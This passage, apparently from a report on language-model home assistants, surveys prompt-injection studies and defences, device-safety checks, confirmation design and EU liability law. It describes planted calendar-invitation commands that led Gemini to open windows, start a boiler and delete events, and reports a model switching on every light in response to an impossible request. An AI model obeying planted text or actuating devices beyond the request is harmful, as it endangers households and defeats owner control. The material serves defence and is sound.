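- Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models that operate a computer through typed commands. Attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% and was slightly lower for models with better exam scores (r = −0.28).
- A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) drew over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

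#### Faulty measurements

Some high attack success rates come from faulty tests. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined a benchmark that had reported a 62.8% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B. Thirty-nine of the benchmark's 43 planted commands had never reached the model. The scoring program also counted an attack as successful whenever the model used a function the attacker wanted, even if it used it for the user's own task. After Shaw corrected these faults, the model read the planted text in 41 cases and never obeyed it.

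The same model obeyed 3.6% of planted commands in Xu and colleagues' test and 27.1% in Yu and colleagues', so a susceptibility figure means little without the test it came from. A model can also obey few planted commands because it is unable to carry them out. One of Shaw's models could not write a valid function call for any of ten trivial tasks, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

Kavathekar and colleagues found that small models are "generally robust" to prompt injection, but they used "prompt injection" to mean adding random characters to requests. Those characters contain no commands, so the finding doesn't show whether small models resist planted commands.

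### The calendar invitations

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini in its web version, its phone app and Google Assistant. In the three that involved home devices, they sent a calendar invitation to one of their own accounts. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation along with the real appointments. It treated part of the invitation as instructions and used its access to Google Home to open the windows, start the boiler or switch the lights. Other attacks deleted calendar events, revealed the subjects of emails and started a video call that showed the user.

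The researchers tested the attacks only on their own accounts and devices, and filmed the results. Gemini runs on large models in Google's data centres, so these attacks don't show how small models would behave. They do show that when an assistant reads strangers' text and also controls devices in a house, a stranger can use that text to operate the devices. The language model followed the command, and the software behind it executed the resulting call because the call was valid and the model had permission to make it.

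Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a reply printed with the paper, Google lists the changes it made. Gemini now asks the user to confirm risky operations, including device control. A classifier filters malicious instructions out of the content Gemini reads, and another defence removes suspicious links. Google reports that its defences held when it reran the original attacks and many variations. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) also describes reminders in the prompt to ignore instructions in the content, and notices that tell users when Gemini has blocked something.

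The researchers also rated the risk of each attack with and without defences. With defences, the rating for opening the windows fell from critical to medium, and the ratings for switching on the boiler or the lights fell from high to low. The lower ratings are the researchers' judgement of defences they proposed, only some of which match Google's. They did not repeat the attacks after Google's changes, so the evidence that these changes work comes from Google.

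In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google now generates variants of each newly discovered attack, retrains its classifiers on them, and limits which functions Gemini can use in sequence.

### Separating data from instructions

A developer can mark outside text as data or remind the model what the user asked. Both defences are easy to add because they only change the prompt. Xu and colleagues compared these and other defences on eight open models, seven with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and one with 32 billion.

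| Defence | Planted commands carried out (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 47.2 |
| Marking outside text as data | 16.5 | 43.7 |
| Repeating the user's request | 13.0 | 47.6 |
| Choosing the functions before reading | 3.0 | 32.7 |
| Detecting planted commands | 3.0 | 26.7 |
| CapLite | 0.0 | 25.6 |

Marking outside text made almost no difference. Adding warnings to the prompt worked better. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, warnings cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially effective attacks. The 19 models tested included large hosted ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may follow warnings better than small models do. In the Wactorz test, Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, did not follow an explicit warning against substituting devices.

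Small models seem to represent the difference between instructions and data even when they fail to act on it. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier correctly ranked a command the user had authorised against one that was only part of a text about 92% of the time, even when quotation marks were misleading. Changing the internal state directly was less reliable. An adjustment based on earlier attacks in a simulated Slack workspace cut attack success there from 34.6% to 21.2%, but one based on general examples of instructions and data cut it only to 33.8%.

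Training can teach a model to ignore planted commands. In *Meta-SecAlign*, such fine-tuning made attacks succeed less often on all three Llama models. A developer could fine-tune a home model in the same way, using examples in which a message contains a command and the correct output only reads the message aloud. But most published tests use fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defence. Shaw cites work in which attackers adapted their attacks to eight defences and broke all of them, with success rates above 50%.

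### Deciding on actions before reading

CapLite does not depend on the model resisting anything. It works in four steps:

1. The model sees only the user's request and the function definitions, and commits to a list of actions. It can leave blanks for details that it has to look up.
2. It reads the relevant messages, files or pages, using only functions that can't change anything.
3. It fills each blank by choosing from values that software has extracted.
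4. Ordinary software checks that the request itself names every recipient, amount or object that an action affects. If it doesn't, the assistant asks the user.

Text that arrives in step 2 can't add an action, because the list is already complete. Across all 15 models, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The protection needs both the fixed list and the check in step 4. When Xu and colleagues let the model add actions after reading, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded on the eight models in the table, and when they instead removed the check, 106 did.

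With CapLite, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1% over the 15 models. In 43% of the failures, the model had committed to the wrong actions or left one out, and in most of these cases it had committed to no action at all. Letting the model add actions after reading raised the share of completed tasks by only 2 percentage points on the eight models in the table, so committing early seems to explain little of the drop. CapLite also does not stop planted text from influencing the spoken reply, so an assistant could still repeat a false claim it found in a message.

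The loss might be smaller for a home assistant. "What's on my calendar today?" calls for no device action, so the list in step 1 is empty and text in a calendar invitation can't make the assistant open a window. "Dim the living room lamp" needs no outside text. The design fails on requests such as "If my first meeting is before nine, turn the heating on at six", where the action depends on what the calendar contains. Step 4 would also need adjustment, since people say "the lamp" and not `light.living_room_lamp`. Nobody has measured CapLite on home commands, so the size of the loss there is unknown.

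A simpler rule is to bar device actions once the model has read untrusted text. Nassi and colleagues recommend a version of this rule, in which the assistant can't start other functions after it has used outside data. The bar has to last as long as the text stays in the conversation, because the model rereads the whole conversation at each turn, and an invitation read in one turn could still trigger an action in the next. Software can lift the bar by starting a fresh prompt for each device command, without any messages or web pages in it. The user then can't say "do what she asks" after hearing a message, but the rule is meant to stop that kind of request. Device names remain in the prompt, so the owner should choose them instead of accepting a new device's default name.

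### What running the model locally protects

If speech recognition is local too, nobody can obtain recordings or requests by breaking into a provider's servers. If the computer also has no internet connection, planted text can't make the model send private data to a stranger.

None of this stops a false command from operating a device. A local microphone picks up the television just as well, and a local model receives the user's words and the calendar entry in the same prompt. Planted text could still make the model unlock a door over the home network. *Silent Egress* tested Qwen2.5 7B, an open model that a well-equipped home computer can run.

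Many local assistants are also less exposed because they have no access to email, calendars or the web. A cloud assistant with the same restrictions would have the same advantage. Once connected to a calendar, a local assistant faces the same kind of attack as Gemini did, but without the classifiers that Google runs and keeps retraining. The owner has to rely on whatever defences the assistant's software includes.

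## Checks between the model and the device

Ordinary software should decide whether to allow a function call before it moves a bolt or heats an oven. These checks are needed even when the model tests well. A model that makes no mistakes in 39 trials could still have a failure rate of about 7%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

### Why the model should not approve its own calls

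A model that has confused two devices may well repeat the mistake when reviewing its own call. A planted command can affect both the call and the review if it appears in both prompts. Software outside the model can enforce a rule such as "never unlock a door without a PIN", regardless of what is in the prompt.

AdaHome, the assistant that Lim and colleagues built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, shows what can go wrong when the model decides which commands need a safeguard. The model first sorts each command into three classes. Direct commands name the device and the action, indirect ones imply them ("the room is too hot"), and ambiguous ones depend on the user's preferences ("I want to relax"). AdaHome asks for confirmation only when the model classes a command as ambiguous.

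AdaHome asks for confirmation when a command is ambiguous, so the check doesn't protect against commands that are clear but dangerous. Lim and colleagues describe confirmation as an extra safeguard for sensitive operations such as unlocking doors, but "unlock the front door" is clear and appears in their own list of direct commands. If the model classifies it correctly, AdaHome unlocks the door without asking.

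The model classified 75.6% of the 90 test commands correctly. Lim and colleagues conclude that its mistakes affect speed more than accuracy. But some mistakes, as they note, also change whether AdaHome asks for confirmation, which is a safety problem for a door lock.

The comparison of AdaHome with other designs ran without user feedback, so it doesn't show how many wrong actions confirmation would prevent. It does show that validated calls can still activate the wrong devices. AdaHome got 26 of 30 direct commands right and never activated an extra device. Harmony, another design running on the same model, also validates its calls with fixed rules, but it activated an extra device in 37.8% of cases.

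### From "unlock the front door" to a moved bolt

Suppose the model responds to "Unlock the front door" with `unlock_door(door="front_door")`. The software can then take eight steps.

1. It checks whether the assistant may call `unlock_door` at all. An owner who never unlocks the door by voice can leave this function out.
2. It validates the arguments. The device registry has to contain `front_door`, and that lock has to support remote unlocking.
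3. It reads the current state. If the door is already unlocked, the assistant tells the user and stops.
4. It looks up the rule for this action. In this home, unlocking requires a PIN and is forbidden when nobody is in.
5. It sends a prompt to the owner's phone: "Unlock the front door? Enter your PIN." If nobody answers within 30 seconds, it cancels the request.
6. It checks the state again, because some time has passed, and sends the command to the lock.
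7. It waits for the lock to report that the bolt has moved. Only then does the assistant announce that the door is unlocked.
8. It records the action and offers to lock the door again. If the owner has set a timer, it relocks the door after two minutes, provided that the door is closed.

The record might look like this:

```
{"time": "18:42:07",
 "transcript": "unlock the front door",
 "call": "unlock_door(door=front_door)",
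 "state_before": "locked",
 "rule": "PIN required",
 "confirmation": "PIN accepted on phone",
 "state_after": "unlocked"}
```

If the wrong door opens, the owner can check the record to see whether the recogniser, the model or a rule was at fault. The record should leave out the PIN, and it needs protection because it reveals when people come and go.

Steps 1 and 4 can fail if the software checks only the function's name. Many homes have scenes, which are stored groups of actions. If a scene called "welcome home" unlocks the door, a call to `run_scene` would bypass the rule for `unlock_door`. The software therefore has to apply its rules to every action in the scene.

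If a network fault in step 6 keeps the lock from responding, the software might send the command again. Unlocking a door twice is harmless, but a repeated "toggle" command would lock it again, and a repeated payment would charge the user twice. Functions that set a definite state, such as "unlocked" or "21°C", are safer to repeat than ones that toggle or adjust the current state. For payments, the software can attach a unique number to each order so that the seller can reject a duplicate.

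A device's own report may not be enough for step 7. A lock can report that its bolt is out while the door is open, and only a sensor on the door would detect this. Zou and colleagues give the example of a humidifier that is running while the humidity keeps falling.

### Checking the state of the home

Device states can also show that a request makes no sense. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) tests assistants on requests they can't fulfil. One of its categories covers a device that has already reached its limit, such as a heater at its highest setting. In another, the user wants a room to be cooler or brighter, but no device there can do that. Ordinary software can detect the first case by comparing the device's current setting with its limit, and the second by looking up what each device in the room can change.

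Some dangers come from a combination of devices. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, wrote ten rules for a simulated home in a formal notation. One of them is

□ (HomeMode = Away → Window = Closed)

The box means "at all times", so the window must be closed whenever the home is in "away" mode. In the simulation, older language models played the residents, and a separate program checked at intervals whether the home's state broke a rule. Before making a call, an assistant could run the same check on the state the call would produce, and reject the call if that state breaks a rule.

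People can also make mistakes when they write the rules. In two of the ten, the English description and the formula disagree. According to the description of one rule, the heater should be off when the home is too warm and nobody is in. In the formula, either condition is enough to keep the heater off, so the pipes could freeze in a house left empty all winter.

In *SmartBench*, Zou and colleagues tested whether a language model could find dangerous states instead. They used 4,400 records of device states, half of them containing a fault such as a door left unlocked while the residents were out. The next table shows the results for three models on snapshots of a single moment.

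| Model | Faults detected (%) | Normal states flagged as faults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.3 | 37.5 |

Qwen3 8B, the smallest of the three, flagged normal states almost as often as faulty ones, so its warnings were weak evidence of a fault. GPT-5 did much better, but it would still raise about one false alarm a day if it checked the home before each of 20 daily commands.

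The models did worse on sequences of events, such as a tap left running for hours. Zou and colleagues ranked them by F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of warnings that are right) and recall R (the share of faults detected):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, 67.6%, but it flagged 78.2% of the normal sequences. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 66.7%. Only the two Gemini models beat that, by less than a percentage point. Newer models may do better, and many of the faults in the test are artificial. Even so, a known danger, such as an unlocked door in an empty house, needs a fixed rule. A model is more useful for suggesting problems that nobody has written a rule for, as long as it only alerts the user.

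### A rule for each level of risk

The rule in step 4 should depend on how much harm a wrong action could do and whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | Who is affected | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | Yes, at once | Disturbed sleep | People in the room | Valid arguments |
| Change a thermostat | Yes, but the room takes hours to recover | Dangerous cold or heat | Everyone at home, especially infants and frail people | Upper and lower limits |
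| Turn on an oven | Only before something burns | Burns or a fire | The household and neighbours | Somebody in the kitchen, confirmation and a timer |
| Unlock a door | The lock, but not a burglary | Theft or violence | Everyone at home | PIN or approval on a phone |
| Make a payment | Only if the seller or bank agrees | Lost money | The account holder | Amount and recipient read back, a PIN and a spending limit |

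These levels apply to actions rather than devices. Turning an oven off is much safer than turning it on, and locking a door is usually less risky than unlocking it. Requiring a PIN for both locking and unlocking would make the home less safe if it led people to stop locking the door by voice.

Software can't always determine the risk from the type of device. A smart plug appears in the device registry as a switch, whether it powers a lamp, a fan heater or a medical device. "Turn everything off" is harmless if the plug powers a lamp but could be fatal if it powers a medical device. The owner therefore has to assign a risk level to each plug, and a cautious default would exclude plugs from group commands until the owner has done so.

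Limits also block some useful settings. For example, the Distil Labs home model can't leave an empty house at 50°F. The software could allow such a setting if the user confirms it.

### What to read back, and how often to ask

A confirmation prompt should name the action, the device and any value that matters, as in "Unlock the front door?" or "Pay 15 euros to the pizza shop?" The software should write this sentence from the validated call, because a sentence written by the model may not match the call, as Birkmose and colleagues found with compressed models. Since some numbers sound alike, the assistant could read 15 back as "one five".

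A spoken "yes" is weak evidence of consent. It could come from the television or from someone answering another person, and it passes through the same recogniser that may have misheard the command. A spoken PIN is little better because anyone in the room can hear it and use it later. For locks and payments, approval on a phone is safer because it uses a separate device that the owner has already unlocked.

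People who see the same prompt many times tend to approve it without paying attention. If an assistant asked about each of 20 commands a day, and one prompt in 500 was for a wrong action, the owner would face 7,300 prompts a year and need to refuse only about 15. Asking only about high-risk actions might reduce the number of prompts to one or two a day, and having the owner say the device's name ("Say 'front door' to unlock it") makes an automatic "yes" less likely.

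AdaHome tries to reduce the number of prompts by learning from earlier answers. It stores each confirmed or corrected action and gives it a weight:

weight = similarity³ × e^(−0.1 × days)

AdaHome estimates the probability that the user wants a device on from a weighted average of past choices. A past choice has more weight if its command is similar in meaning to the new one, and it loses about half its weight in a week. In simulated sequences of eight commands, AdaHome repeated a stable preference 87.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a system that put past interactions in the prompt.

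This works well for lamps, but past approval shouldn't authorise a new unlocking. Suppose the user said "guests are arriving" one, two and three days ago and approved unlocking the door each time, but left it locked on the same command ten days ago. The formula gives

(0.905 + 0.819 + 0.741) / (0.905 + 0.819 + 0.741 + 0.368) ≈ 0.87

The system would estimate an 87% probability that the user wants the door unlocked. The estimate may be right about the user's habits, but it doesn't account for who is outside tonight. The system could use it to prepare the call and still require the PIN.

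### When a delay is dangerous

The same checks can do harm in an emergency. Someone who has fallen may be unable to reach a phone to let the paramedics in. Pain or smoke may change the person's voice enough for speaker verification to reject it.

The software therefore needs separate rules for emergencies, and the owner has to choose them beforehand. If a smoke alarm is sounding, for example, the assistant could accept "unlock the front door" from an indoor microphone without asking for a PIN. This slightly raises the risk of a false unlocking, but only during an alarm. The door must also open by hand from the inside, because a fire can cut off the power or the network.

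The assistant should treat silence differently in an emergency. If it asks whether to unlock a door and nobody answers, it should leave the door locked. After it detects a possible fall, however, a person who doesn't answer may be unconscious. The assistant could announce, "I'll call your daughter in 20 seconds unless you say stop", and make the call if nobody responds. A mistaken call to a relative does little harm, so the assistant can act on weaker evidence than it would need to unlock a door.

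A language model shouldn't be the only way to detect an emergency. In *PromptShield Home*, every version that used a model missed the one real fall, and even GPT-5 missed nearly a third of the faults in the *SmartBench* snapshots. A smoke alarm should sound without waiting for the assistant.

When a check fails in ordinary use, the assistant should explain why and offer another way: "I can't unlock the door without your PIN. You can use the app or your key." Wactorz's expected output for an impossible request is an empty list, which gives the user no explanation unless other software adds one.

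### How many tests a safety claim needs

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For Claude Sonnet 5, which refused all 39 impossible device requests in the test by Kasnesis and colleagues, this gives

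1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 0.074

Its true rate of over-actuation on such requests could be as high as 7.4%. The next table gives the upper limit for other numbers of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to AdaHome, which activated no extra device in 30 direct commands. Lim and colleagues ran each experiment three times, but with greedy decoding the repeats were mostly a check that the model gave the same answers, so the total shouldn't be counted as 90 independent trials.

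One failure makes the claim more expensive. To show a rate below 0.1% with a single failure, a developer needs about 4,700 trials.

If a household gives 20 commands a day and one in 50 is impossible to carry out, it makes 146 impossible requests a year. An assistant that failed on 7.4% of these would operate a wrong device about 11 times a year. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this would happen about once in seven years. Across 100,000 such homes, even the lower rate would lead to about 14,600 wrong actions a year, which is acceptable for lamps but not for front doors.

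The formula also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Claude Sonnet 5's perfect score covered only direct device requests. Given five requests for automations that the building could not support, it wrote plans for four. In the live trial, it responded to a request for an impossible automation by switching on every light in the house. Likewise, testing 3,000 rewordings of ten requests in one home provides little evidence about other homes.

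Checks outside the model reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the model wrongly proposes an action at rate r and the user approves a wrong proposal at rate a. If the two are independent, the wrong action happens at rate

r × a

If users approve 5% of wrong proposals, r only has to be below 2% for the combined rate to be below 0.1%. Showing that r is below 2% takes about 150 trials without a failure instead of 3,000. But the developer also has to measure how often real users approve wrong proposals, including users who have already seen hundreds of prompts. AdaHome's evaluation didn't measure this.

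### Who answers for a wrong action

#### Security duties in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. It lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as important products of class I, along with smart door locks, security cameras and alarm systems. Makers of important products face a stricter assessment before selling them. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains that manufacturers of ordinary products, such as a connected coffee machine, can certify compliance themselves.

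A fully local assistant that never connects to the internet may fall outside the listed category. The official description, as quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird, refers to products that "communicate on the public Internet" as a core function. A smart lock that the assistant controls would still belong to class I.

Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A manufacturer might have to report an attack that used planted commands to open doors. A model that unlocks the wrong door by mistake has not necessarily caused a security incident, so the Act may not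 apply to the most common errors.

#### Compensation in the EU

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for harm. It extends the definition of a product to software and treats software developers, including developers of AI systems, as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

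The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December, which some summaries still give. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so when Reed Smith reviewed their progress, less than four months before the deadline. Germany's new rules also take effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

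It is hard to prove why a language model chose the wrong device. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. Records of calls, rules and confirmations may therefore help either side show what happened.

The directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A user whose assistant pays the wrong person would have to rely on a contract, payment rules or other national law to recover the money. The directive also does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so an owner who builds an assistant from such software may have no manufacturer to claim against if it fails.

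The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. In a home, these companies could include the makers of the model, the assistant and the lock. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to revive such rules.

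#### The UK and the United States

Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new product liability rules by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. In the rest of the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but its definition of a product doesn't mention software. UK security rules for connected products, in effect since April 2024, ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates.

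In the United States, claims over a wrong action have traditionally rested on state product-liability and negligence law, and courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, that law mainly addresses unauthorised access, not errors in interpreting the owner's commands.
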